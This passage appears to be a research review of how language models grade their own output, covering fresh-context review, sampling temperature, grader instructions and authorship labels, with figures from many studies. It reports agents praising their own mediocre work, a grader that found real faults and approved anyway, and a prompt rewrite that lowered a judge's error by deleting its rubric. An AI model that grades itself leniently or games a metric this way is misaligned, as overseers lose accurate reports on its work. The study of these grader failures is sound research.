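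The remaining result has weaknesses too. The model reviewed the Korean texts in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. English may have helped its reasoning, but the program that matched reported problems to planted errors compared keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. Song also didn't track which errors the second review found again. If that review tended to leave out errors the first had already reported, its score would fall even if the model's judgement hadn't become worse.

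Planted errors are also a weak test of whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Suppose a model writes `return items[-n:] if n else []`, and a researcher shortens it to `return items[-n:]`. The model handled the case where `n` is zero in its original line, so it may well notice that the case is now missing. If the model had left the case out itself, it would be less likely to catch the omission during review. The original session also contains no reasoning that defends a planted error, and Khullar and colleagues found little self-attribution bias on text that the grader hadn't written. Song's reviewers may therefore have had little bias for a fresh session to remove.

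### What a fresh context removes

The three studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they used different mistakes and asked for different things.

| Study | Whose mistakes | What the model had to do | Advantage of moving the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | The model's own | Rate a patch | AUROC of 0.99, against 0.92 or 0.89 |
| Tsui | Planted, or another model's | Continue or respond, with no request to check | Large, but much smaller for reasoning models |
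| Song | Planted | List the problems | Clear only over a second review |

The experiment by Khullar and colleagues is the closest to ordinary self-grading, because the models wrote the mistakes themselves and were then asked to judge their work. It is also the most direct evidence for reviewing in a fresh context. However, the researchers tested only short conversations, not long sessions in which an agent works through many steps and has far more earlier work to defend.

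In a new conversation, the answer no longer appears in the model's own turn, and the reasoning and any earlier verdict are gone. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing only the earlier reasoning, using rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase through pictures and the arrangement of letters. They chose points where two recent Qwen models had a wrong candidate answer and had noticed that something didn't fit. The models then continued with either all their earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a short account of the evidence and the conflict.

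| Model and context | Kept the wrong answer | Found the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, with earlier reasoning | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, without it | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, with earlier reasoning | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, without it | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Without their earlier reasoning, the models gave up wrong answers much more readily but rarely found the right ones. Three quarters of Qwen 3.8 Max's attempts ended with a different wrong answer or none. The models also made more errors when their earlier answer had been right. The samples were small, with 60 wrong answers for one model and 44 for the other, and the models were solving puzzles rather than grading. Still, the results suggest that a fresh context can reduce false approvals without making the grader much better at finding the right answer, and that it may increase false rejections.

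Reviewing in a new conversation does not remove correlated errors or self-preference. The studies that measured self-preference usually showed graders the answers in a new conversation and still found it.

### What the new grader needs to know

A grader in a new conversation doesn't know what the user asked for unless someone passes it on. For example, `items[-n:]` returns the whole list when `n` is zero. That is wrong if the user asked for an empty list, but may be good enough if the messaging program never calls the function with zero. A grader that sees only the code has to guess which is the case, and might reject code that meets the user's needs. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the grader in the new conversation received the bug report as well as the patch, so its advantage didn't come from knowing less about the task.

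Passing on the original request didn't improve the fresh reviews in Song's experiment. Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can find without knowing the request. But a reviewer does need to know the request to judge whether a program does what it should. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a separate model call both the programming problem and the draft solution, and asked it to return a final program without running any code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts this way, it fixed 21 and broke 6, raising the share of 116 problems it solved from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 3 and broke 3, so it stayed at 91.4%. The researchers didn't try a review in the original conversation, so we can't say how much the separate call contributed.

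The conversation may contain other useful evidence. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol review code from three coding agents, one of which used the same model. Reviewers that saw the code changes and the rest of the project found 23.0% of the known problems. With the agent's full work record as well, they found 25.9%, but the record helped in only four of six set-ups. Selecting or organising the material worked better, and the best version reached 30.4%. In one case, an agent had noted that its new function would still apply developers' custom conversion rules. The note prompted the reviewer to run a test, which showed that the function did not apply them.

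Here the reviewer treated the record as evidence about someone's work, not as its own side of a conversation. This suggests a way to keep the information in the record without the commitment to earlier output, though Luo and colleagues didn't compare it with a review in the original conversation. However, in *SWE-PRBench*, reviewers did worse when they also received structured information about the surrounding code than when they saw only the changes.

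*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a company's system that starts three types of reviewing agents with selected material instead of the earlier conversation. One type works from the source code alone, another can consult external sources, and a third looks through the project's review rules and opens those it identifies as relevant. A new conversation has to process its material from the beginning, while a follow-up question can reuse computation from the existing conversation. In Song's experiment this extra processing was small, because a review took about 5,000 tokens, while sessions that produce the kind of text reviewed often run to more than 50,000.

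## What does lowering the sampling temperature change?

Lowering the temperature makes a grader's verdicts more repeatable, but not more correct. If a grader leans towards approving a wrong answer, a lower temperature makes that false approval more likely. Studies of recent graders mostly support this. At a temperature of zero, verdicts vary much less between runs, but several known biases stay about the same size. Many current models also no longer let developers set the temperature.

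### A yes-or-no verdict

Suppose a grader answers with a single token, "yes" or "no". The model computes a score for each token, and the software divides both scores by the temperature *T* before it turns them into probabilities. If the grader approves an answer with probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* it approves with probability

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

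Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds of approval to the power 1/*T*. Say the grader approves the faulty line `items[-n:]` with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 1.5², or 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

| Approval at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.5 | At *T* = 0.2 | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
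| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0 |

At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the more likely token instead. This removes random variation from the grader's verdicts, but it also makes a slight lean in either direction absolute. A grader that was only slightly more likely to approve the faulty line than to reject it now approves it every time.

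Lowering the temperature can make an approval stronger or weaker evidence that an answer is right. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*, the share of right answers approved divided by the share of wrong ones approved. If, at a temperature of 1, the grader approves each right answer with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.4, the factor is 2.25. Near zero, the same grader approves all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. But if it approves each wrong answer with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1, the factor falls from 1.5 to 1 as the temperature nears zero, because the grader ends up approving everything.

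A grader is more likely to approve some wrong answers than others, so lowering the temperature may not change the overall share it approves. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 it approves half of the wrong answers with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. At zero, it approves all of the first half and none of the second. The average is 50% at any temperature, but at 1 the grader may reject a wrong answer on a second check after approving it once, while at zero it approves the same wrong answers every time.

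Lowering the temperature therefore makes repeated checks less useful. A grader that approves the faulty line with probability 0.6 will approve it five times in a row only about 8% of the time, so a developer could require five approvals. But a right answer with an approval probability of 0.9 would pass all five checks only 59% of the time. At temperature zero, the rule would do almost nothing, because the second to fifth checks would repeat the first.

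### When the model reasons before its verdict

The formula applies when the model gives its verdict straight away. If the model reasons first, the reasoning mostly determines the verdict. For example, once a grader has written that the code returns the whole list when `n` is zero, it will almost certainly reject the code at any ordinary temperature. Temperature then mainly affects how the model samples each token of the reasoning.

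Lowering the temperature can reverse the grader's usual verdict, because the most likely way to begin a review may not lead to the verdict that most reviews reach. Suppose the grader starts its review of `items[-n:]` in one of three ways. With probability 0.40 it tries `n` equal to one, finds no problem and approves. With probability 0.35 it tries `n` equal to zero and rejects. With probability 0.25 it lists the edge cases, comes to zero and rejects. At a temperature of 1, the grader rejects the line 60% of the time. At 0.2, the most likely opening becomes more common, and the grader approves 62% of the time. At zero, it always tries `n` equal to one and approves.

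A majority vote over several reviews at a temperature of 1 would settle on rejection here, so voting and lowering the temperature are different remedies for a grader that reasons. They are much more alike for a grader that answers immediately, because both make its more likely verdict more frequent, though voting does so more slowly and takes more compute. If such a grader approves a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three approves it 65% of the time and a majority vote of eleven 75% of the time.

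### The generator's temperature and the grader's

A developer sets the temperature separately for each call, so the generator and the grader can have different temperatures. They must share one only when a single call writes both the answer and the grade.

Lowering the generator's temperature also removes some random slips from its answers, and these are the mistakes a second look is most likely to catch. The remaining mistakes are more often ones the model makes consistently, so a grader from the same model should catch a smaller share of them, even if the answers are better overall. A lower temperature also produces text that the model finds more predictable. If graders favour predictable text, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed, this could slightly strengthen self-preference. At temperature zero, the generator is of little use for self-consistency, which needs several different answers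 to vote on.

### The case for zero temperature

The best-known argument for lowering the temperature comes from Liu and colleagues, in the 2024 dispute over self-correction. They used the formula above to show that verdicts become more random as the temperature rises. They concluded that a model at temperature zero is less likely to give a wrong verdict, because more of its verdicts reflect what it has learned. This follows only if the more likely verdict is the right one. That is true on average for a grader that is usually right, but not for the answers the model misjudges, which are the ones a grader is supposed to catch.

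In one test, GPT-3.5 answered 1,221 common-sense questions, reviewed each answer and then gave a final one, at the same temperature for all three steps. Temperature hardly affected the first answers, of which 75.9% were right at zero and 74.5% at 1. It had more effect on the review, which raised the score by 0.1 points at zero and lowered it by 1.9 points at 1.

To isolate the review, Liu and colleagues then kept the first answers from the run at temperature zero and varied the temperature only for the later stages. The review lowered the score by 2.4 points at a temperature of 1 and by 3.5 points at 1.5, so the loss came from the later stages and not from worse first answers. Those stages include both the verdict and the final answer, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

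The counts of changed answers, from the runs with one temperature throughout, show how cooling helped.

| GPT-3.5 | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 12 | 11 | +1 |
| Temperature 1 | 27 | 50 | −23 |

At temperature zero, the model changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected fewer than half as many wrong answers. It left 265 of its 294 wrong answers unchanged. Lowering the temperature helped mainly by making the model change its answers less often, which preserved more of the right ones.

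Temperature barely affected GPT-4's results. With its first answers fixed, the review gained 3.5 points at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. Liu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 tended to give its reasons before its verdict, while GPT-3.5 gave its verdict first. This fits the reasoning above, although the two models differ in many other ways. The GPT-4 test also had only 200 questions, so each answer was worth half a point.

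The temperature setting that gains the most from a review doesn't always have the best final score. When GPT-4 used one temperature throughout, its largest gain came at zero, where the review raised its score from 81% to 84.5%. At 0.3, it scored 86.5% both before and after the review.

This evidence is now mostly of historical interest. It concerns two old models and one multiple-choice test, and the wording of the review prompt mattered more than the temperature. With the prompt that Huang and colleagues had used, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points even at a temperature of zero.

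### Steadier verdicts, unchanged biases

Newer studies test graders directly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the grader's most common verdict on that question, fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature 0 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both answers in each pair were good, which makes verdicts less stable than they would be if one were bad.

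Steadier verdicts would be enough if randomness were the main problem. Three studies from 2026 suggest that it usually isn't.

Graders differ in severity, or how harshly they mark overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and the harshest model were 219 points apart on average. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero moved the average mark by no more than 9 points for any of the 11 models tested both ways. Sampling accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature therefore removed much of the noise but barely changed severity. Averaging repeated marks "sharpens a biased estimate", as Sunkavalli puts it, because it also reduces noise without correcting severity.

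Graders are also influenced by an earlier grade, which matters for any loop that shows the model its previous score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave it a previous score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. This score lowered the new marks, even though it was unrelated to the text.

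| Temperature | Average change in the mark |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −0.26 |

The false score influenced the grades about equally at every temperature. The effect was much stronger for some models than for others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 22 percentage points fewer texts when the prompt included the false score. Kapetanovic and colleagues changed several details of the prompt at once, so the score alone may not explain the whole effect.

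The third bias is a preference for scores listed in certain places on a marking scale. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) listed descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5 and rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every place. A grader that ignored the order would choose each place 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time. Across six open models, this kind of bias was about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

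A repeatable grader can thus be badly biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 graders at temperature zero and measured how much each favoured an answer because of its position in the pair, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 0.5. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, yet they had the strongest position biases, at 0.19 and 0.13. A developer who only checked whether repeated runs agreed would have missed these biases.

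### Agreement with people

Lowering the temperature can also discard useful information. Suppose a grader gives one story a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. Over many samples, the stories average 3.4 and 3.1. At temperature zero, both score 3.

Xu and colleagues saw this with Qwen3.5-9B. The correlation between its story scores and human scores rose from 0.22 at temperature zero to 0.31 with sampling, although its position bias didn't change. For the other five models, temperature made little difference to the correlation. A developer who can read the token probabilities doesn't need to sample, because a probability-weighted score like the one Panickssery and colleagues used keeps the same information.

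*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) makes the stronger claim that switching sampling off lowers agreement with people. Three open models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. The table shows the models' accuracy against human labels, with the consistent and inconsistent groups weighted equally.

| Grader | No sampling | One sampled verdict | Majority of three |
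|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.3% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

All three models scored slightly lower at temperature zero than with a single sampled verdict, but the differences of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no more than about the normal variation between runs. Voting over several sampled verdicts brought a clearer gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points, so the reason to keep sampling on is that it allows a vote.

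### Wording and order matter more at zero

At a temperature near zero, a grader gives the same verdict each time it receives the same prompt, but a slightly different prompt may produce the opposite verdict. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a grader approves an answer with probability 0.6 under one wording of the prompt and 0.4 under another wording with the same meaning. Both wordings give mixed verdicts, so they are hard to tell apart. Near zero, the grader always approves the answer under the first wording and always rejects it under the second. The average approval rate across the two wordings is 50% at both temperatures.

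Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found this pattern in two recent open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model chose the better answer in 40 pairs, with 48 wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers, and without reasoning first. The researchers divided the chance that two verdicts disagree into parts due to random sampling, to wording and to order. The figures for Qwen, in percentage points of disagreement, are these:

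| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 35.4 | 0.6 |
| Wording of the prompt | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Order of the answers | 5.5 | 17.8 |

Qwen became more consistent overall: two verdicts from different wordings agreed 71% of the time at temperature zero, up from 57%. But most of the remaining disagreement was systematic. The effect of wording also grew in Gemma, by a much smaller 1.4 points, and it grew in both models when Feng and colleagues repeated the test with 320 new pairs. Simpler measures can miss this increase because, with only a few calls per wording, random differences look like differences between wordings. For Qwen, the uncorrected estimate was the same at both temperatures.

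Whether this harms the final decision depends on how a developer combines the verdicts. Feng and colleagues combined four votes for each decision, using two wordings and showing the answers in both orders with each. Lowering Qwen's temperature to zero raised the share of decisions that split two against two from 19% to 39%. In nearly all the ties at temperature zero, Qwen had chosen the answer shown first all four times. Wrong decisions fell by about 13 percentage points because many of them became ties. If a tie counts as no decision, the share of correct decisions did not clearly change. If a coin toss settles each tie, lowering the temperature raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points in a larger pooled sample.

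### What this means for self-preference

None of these studies measured how temperature changes a grader's preference for its own answers. Yagubyan comes closest, by accident, because GPT-4o-mini graded pairs that included one of its own answers. But Yagubyan mentions self-preference only as a possible complication that couldn't be separated from position bias.

The formula shows why lowering the temperature can either raise or lower the measured self-preference. Suppose a grader chooses its own answer with probability 0.8 when that answer comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, an average of 70%. At temperature zero, it chooses its own answer every time. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 instead, the average is 55%. At temperature zero, this grader chooses its own answer when it comes first and the other answer when the order is reversed, so the average falls to 50% and the self-preference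 seems to disappear. The model's underlying scores don't change in either case.

Severity, anchoring and position bias barely changed, so self-preference is unlikely to disappear. Lowering the temperature also doesn't give the grader any knowledge that the generator lacked, so it has no obvious way to reduce correlated errors. It also doesn't move the answer out of the model's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found the most lenient grades.

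### Why zero is not fully repeatable

Even at temperature zero, identical prompts sometimes produce different verdicts. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers usually process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the model's scores.

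These differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if the grader's probability of approval is 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in the next, the verdict at temperature zero flips from yes to no. When the model reasons first, they can change a token wherever two candidates are nearly tied, and everything after it may change too. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's answers varied considerably at temperature zero and suspected the cause was its internal design, which may send each token through different parts of the model.

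Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips at temperature zero to effects of this kind. GPT-4.1-mini was still inconsistent on 7 of the 29 questions and split evenly on one. Answer order may be a simpler explanation for some of these flips. The main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and if the runs at temperature zero did the same, a grader that favours whichever answer comes first would also appear inconsistent.

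Fixing the temperature doesn't keep scores stable when the model changes, either. In Sunkavalli's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, a far larger shift than any that temperature caused.

### When the setting is gone

Users can no longer choose the temperature for many current models. According to the companies' documentation, Anthropic's models have not accepted a custom temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept one either. Google still offers the setting, but for Gemini 3 it recommends keeping the default of 1 and warns that lower values can cause repetitive loops or worse results on hard problems. People who run open models such as Qwen or Gemma themselves can still choose any temperature.

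A developer who can't set the temperature can still get steadier verdicts by asking several times and taking the majority. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict at a temperature of 1 matched the majority of 50 verdicts 87% of the time, and it took the majority of 11 verdicts to raise that to 95%. On the least stable questions, even 15 verdicts reached only about 90%. Like lowering the temperature, voting tends to produce the grader's usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

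Many of these models still offer one control, reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it replies. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to reason differently from one call to the next, so this setting can't replace a low temperature. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 reason before its verdict, the chance that two identical calls disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3%, though its verdicts also seemed to become more accurate.

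More reasoning effort doesn't reliably remove bias. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B's position bias when it graded stories fell sharply from low to medium effort, then rose slightly at high effort. Longer reasoning also had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias in the one model Khullar and colleagues tested.

Anthropic tested self-preference directly using Bloom, its open-source tool for generating tests of a model's behaviour, to give models decisions in which they were themselves one of the options. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less at higher reasoning effort, with the largest improvement between medium and high. This was because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it judged the options more even-handedly. Declining is sensible when a person can appoint another judge, but it leaves an automatic pipeline without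 a verdict. It also requires the model to know which option is its own, and a grader in a fresh context often has no label identifying it.

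## Do separate system instructions make a model a stricter judge of itself?

Separate instructions can easily make a grader stricter, but a stricter grader may reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The most useful instructions specify what to check and how, and a person usually has to supply that knowledge. Very few experiments have changed only the instructions of a model grading its own work, so much of the evidence comes from models that graded the work of other models or people.

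### What instructions can and cannot change

System instructions change which words are likely to come next, but the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, still determine what it knows and what it overlooks. A developer can use the instructions to set the grader's role, its criteria, how good an answer must be to pass and what counts as evidence. For the messaging program, the generator's instructions might read:

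> You fix bugs in a messaging program. Read the bug report, change as little code as you can, and return the patch with a one-sentence explanation.

The grader starts in a new conversation with the bug report, the patch and different instructions:

> You decide whether a patch is ready for release. The function must return the last `n` items of a list for every whole number `n` from zero up. Work out what the patched function returns when `n` is 0, 1, and larger than the list's length, and write down each result before your verdict. Reject the patch if any result is wrong, and name the input that fails. Otherwise approve it, and don't ask for style changes. The author's explanation is not evidence that the patch works.

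A grader with these instructions has a good chance of rejecting `items[-n:]`, largely because the person who wrote them thought to list zero. If that person writes only "check the edge cases", the grader has to think of zero itself, and it is the same model that forgot zero when it wrote the fix. The list also doesn't help if the model wrongly believes that `items[-0:]` returns an empty list, because it will then check the right case and still approve the patch. Running the code would expose this mistake, but instructions would prevent it only if their author already knew about it.

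### Anthropic's separate grader

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of building websites and whole applications with a separate generator and grader. Agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a layout looks good.

Giving the grading to a separate agent did not make it strict enough by itself. In early runs the grader found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions to correct them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, though the grader still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. The engineer found tuning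 a separate grader far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. But each round also added the engineer's judgement to the prompt, so the final grades didn't depend only on what the model would have caught without that help.

The engineer asked a single agent and the full system to each build a program for making video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the player's input. The full system produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. We can't attribute that difference to the grader's instructions, because the full system also had a planner that expanded the one-sentence request into a list of 16 features, and its grader worked in its own context and could click through the running application in a browser.

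In the design work, the engineer also gave the grader example scores with detailed explanations. Both the generator and the grader received the grading criteria. Even the first designs, made before the grader had given any feedback, were better than those made without any such prompting, so the criteria helped partly by improving the generator's own work.

The grader became less useful when the engineer replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 was near the limit of what it could do alone, and the grader found important problems throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could handle more of the work reliably, and for those parts the grader only added time and cost, though it still helped with the hardest parts. These are one engineer's observations on a few projects, without counts of false approvals or false rejections, so they can't show how accurate the grader became.

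### Stricter is not the same as more accurate

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a lenient grader approves 63 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. With stricter instructions, it approves 49 right answers and 12 wrong ones. False approvals fall from 21 to 12, but false rejections rise from 7 to 21, so total mistakes rise from 28 to 33. The grader has only raised its threshold for approval and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The higher threshold can still be worthwhile if a false approval does much more harm than a false rejection. A grader that had become better at telling the answers apart would make fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of the other, for example by approving 63 right answers and only 12 wrong ones.

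Harsh instructions can also make a grader reject answers almost at random. If the lenient grader rejected one in seven of the answers it used to approve, regardless of quality, it would approve 54 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Of the approved answers, 75% would be right, the same as before.

In the 2024 dispute over self-correction, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model to review its answer. One, which Huang and colleagues had used, told the model to "find problems" and then improve the answer based on those problems. Another asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where its logic went wrong. The third, a neutral wording, asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer and to give reasons.

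GPT-4 averaged 89.09% across six sets of questions before any review. Its average was 80.52% after looking for problems, 86.66% after checking whether the answer was correct, and 89.65% with the neutral wording. The largest drop was on questions about whether a sports statement was plausible, where looking for problems cut its score from 90.86% to 56.85%.

This table shows what went wrong for GPT-3.5 on 1,221 common-sense questions. Liu and colleagues recorded whether the model changed its answer, not whether it judged the answer correct, so a right answer that it changed stands for a false rejection, and a wrong answer that it kept stands for a false approval.

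| Wording of the review | False rejections, of 927 right answers | False approvals, of 294 wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired | Score after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems | 149 | 219 | 32 | 66.3% |
| Is it correct? | 57 | 239 | 16 | 72.6% |
| Neutral | 11 | 265 | 12 | 76.0% |

The "find problems" wording produced 46 fewer false approvals than the neutral wording, but 138 more false rejections. It therefore rejected three more right answers for every additional wrong answer it rejected. Since there were about three right answers for every wrong one to begin with, the extra rejections were spread almost at random across right and wrong answers. Of the answers approved under "find problems", 78.0% were right, compared with 77.6% under the neutral wording.

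These models are old, and not all of them reacted this way. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model looked for problems, its average score rose slightly, from 55.15% to 55.97%. The wording also appeared in the user's messages in the original conversation, not in a separate grader's system instructions.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, isolated the effect of a role more cleanly by having six models mark 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5, once with a neutral prompt and once in the role of a strict judge. People gave the essays an average of 3.49. The models averaged 3.35 with the neutral prompt and 2.73 as strict judges, so strictness moved their marks further from people's. Their typical error (root-mean-square error, or RMSE) rose from 0.64 to 0.97. But the models ranked the essays about equally well with either prompt. Their correlation with human rankings was 0.504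 with the neutral prompt and 0.499 with the strict one.

The size of the error and the quality of the ranking can move separately because

$$\text{RMSE}^2=(\text{average shift})^2+(\text{spread of the remaining errors})^2$$

On average, the neutral judges marked 0.14 below people and the strict judges 0.75 below. Subtracting these average differences leaves a spread of about 0.63 for the neutral judges and 0.62 for the strict ones. The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over six models, but it suggests that the strict role lowered the marks and did little else. The result was similar for 700 summaries of news articles.

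Adding a lenient judge didn't cancel the strict judge's effect. A strict and a lenient copy of the same model graded essays, saw each other's marks, and could revise their own over four rounds. Their final average was 2.90, much closer to the strict judges' 2.73 than to the neutral judges' 3.35. People had written the essays, so the model wasn't grading its own output.

A judge's average error can fall even when the judge can no longer tell good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its marks for code closer to a set of reference marks. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no marks, so the software filled in a 3 every time, for good and bad code alike. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the typical reference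 mark than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s.

### Strict and lenient personas

How much a persona matters depends on the model. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small open models different personas through system prompts, showed them the reference answer, and had them judge whether solutions were correct. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were right.

| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
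|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate verdict | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, immediate verdict | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, after reasoning | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

The lenient persona allowed partial credit, and Laddha and colleagues think this led Llama to accept wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. They also think the strict persona made Phi-4-mini second-guess right answers. Qwen3-4B improved with both personas, so strictness can't explain its improvement. Qwen3-14B hardly changed, perhaps because comparing a solution with a reference answer leaves a capable judge little room for interpretation. A grader without a reference answer could be more sensitive to its instructions.

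Half the solutions that Llama judged were its own, but the published averages combine them with solutions from a larger Qwen model, so we can't tell from the averages whether a strict persona makes a model less lenient towards itself.

The closest test of this question is small and undated. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B mark explanations from four models, including its own, on nine criteria. The original coherence prompt already specified "very critical" evaluations, but the average coherence marks were still above 4.8 out of 5. Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair.

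The judge's average mark for the coherence of its own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while its marks for the other three models fell by only 0.39 to 0.53. Overton concludes that the judge was much harsher on itself, but this rests on coherence alone. On the other eight criteria, its marks for its own work fell by about as much as its marks for other models' work. Overton had no correct marks to compare with, so the lower coherence marks could be either a correction or an overreaction.

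Warning the grader about its bias may not help either, since the warning that Barzdukas and colleagues tried reversed none of Llama's unjustified choices.

### Telling the grader who wrote the answer

A developer who wants a stricter grader might tell it that someone else wrote the answer. Chae and colleagues found that models gave a set of story elements higher marks when it was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled "another language model". They also compared both labels with no label, and the pattern varied between the ten models.

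Six of the ten models gave higher marks when the work was labelled as their own and lower marks when it was labelled as another model's, compared with no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their marks by 0.28 and 0.44 points for work labelled as their own, but showed no clear change for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its marks by 0.34 points for work labelled as another model's, but showed no clear change for work labelled as its own. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower marks with either label than with none.

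Attributing the answer to another model would therefore make GPT-5.5 stricter, but it would have about the same effect on Claude Opus 4.7 as leaving the author out. Since the task had no correct marks, we can't tell whether the stricter marks were more accurate. Leaving the author out avoids both shifts and doesn't require a false statement.

The kind of author named in a label may matter too. In an earlier study that Chae and colleagues cite, judges favoured work labelled as an expert's most, an ordinary person's less, and a language model's least. OpenAI's review prompt, which attributes code to "another engineer", might therefore have a different effect from one that names another model. But the effect of a label may be small, as it was in Khullar and colleagues' experiment with code and in the medical study.

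### Rewording the answer

Even without a label, the wording of an answer might reveal its author. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to make the author harder to recognize. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, gave their reasons, and then compared their own answers with other models'. Before the comparison, a separate model replaced two words in the judging model's answer with synonyms.

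The table shows how often four of the judges chose the right answer when their own was wrong.

| Judge | Original wording | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers. The rewording also had much less effect on models comparing two other models' answers, which suggests that it mainly disrupted something specific to self-grading. Six of the nine models tested also became more accurate overall, counting the pairs where their own answer was right. But three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

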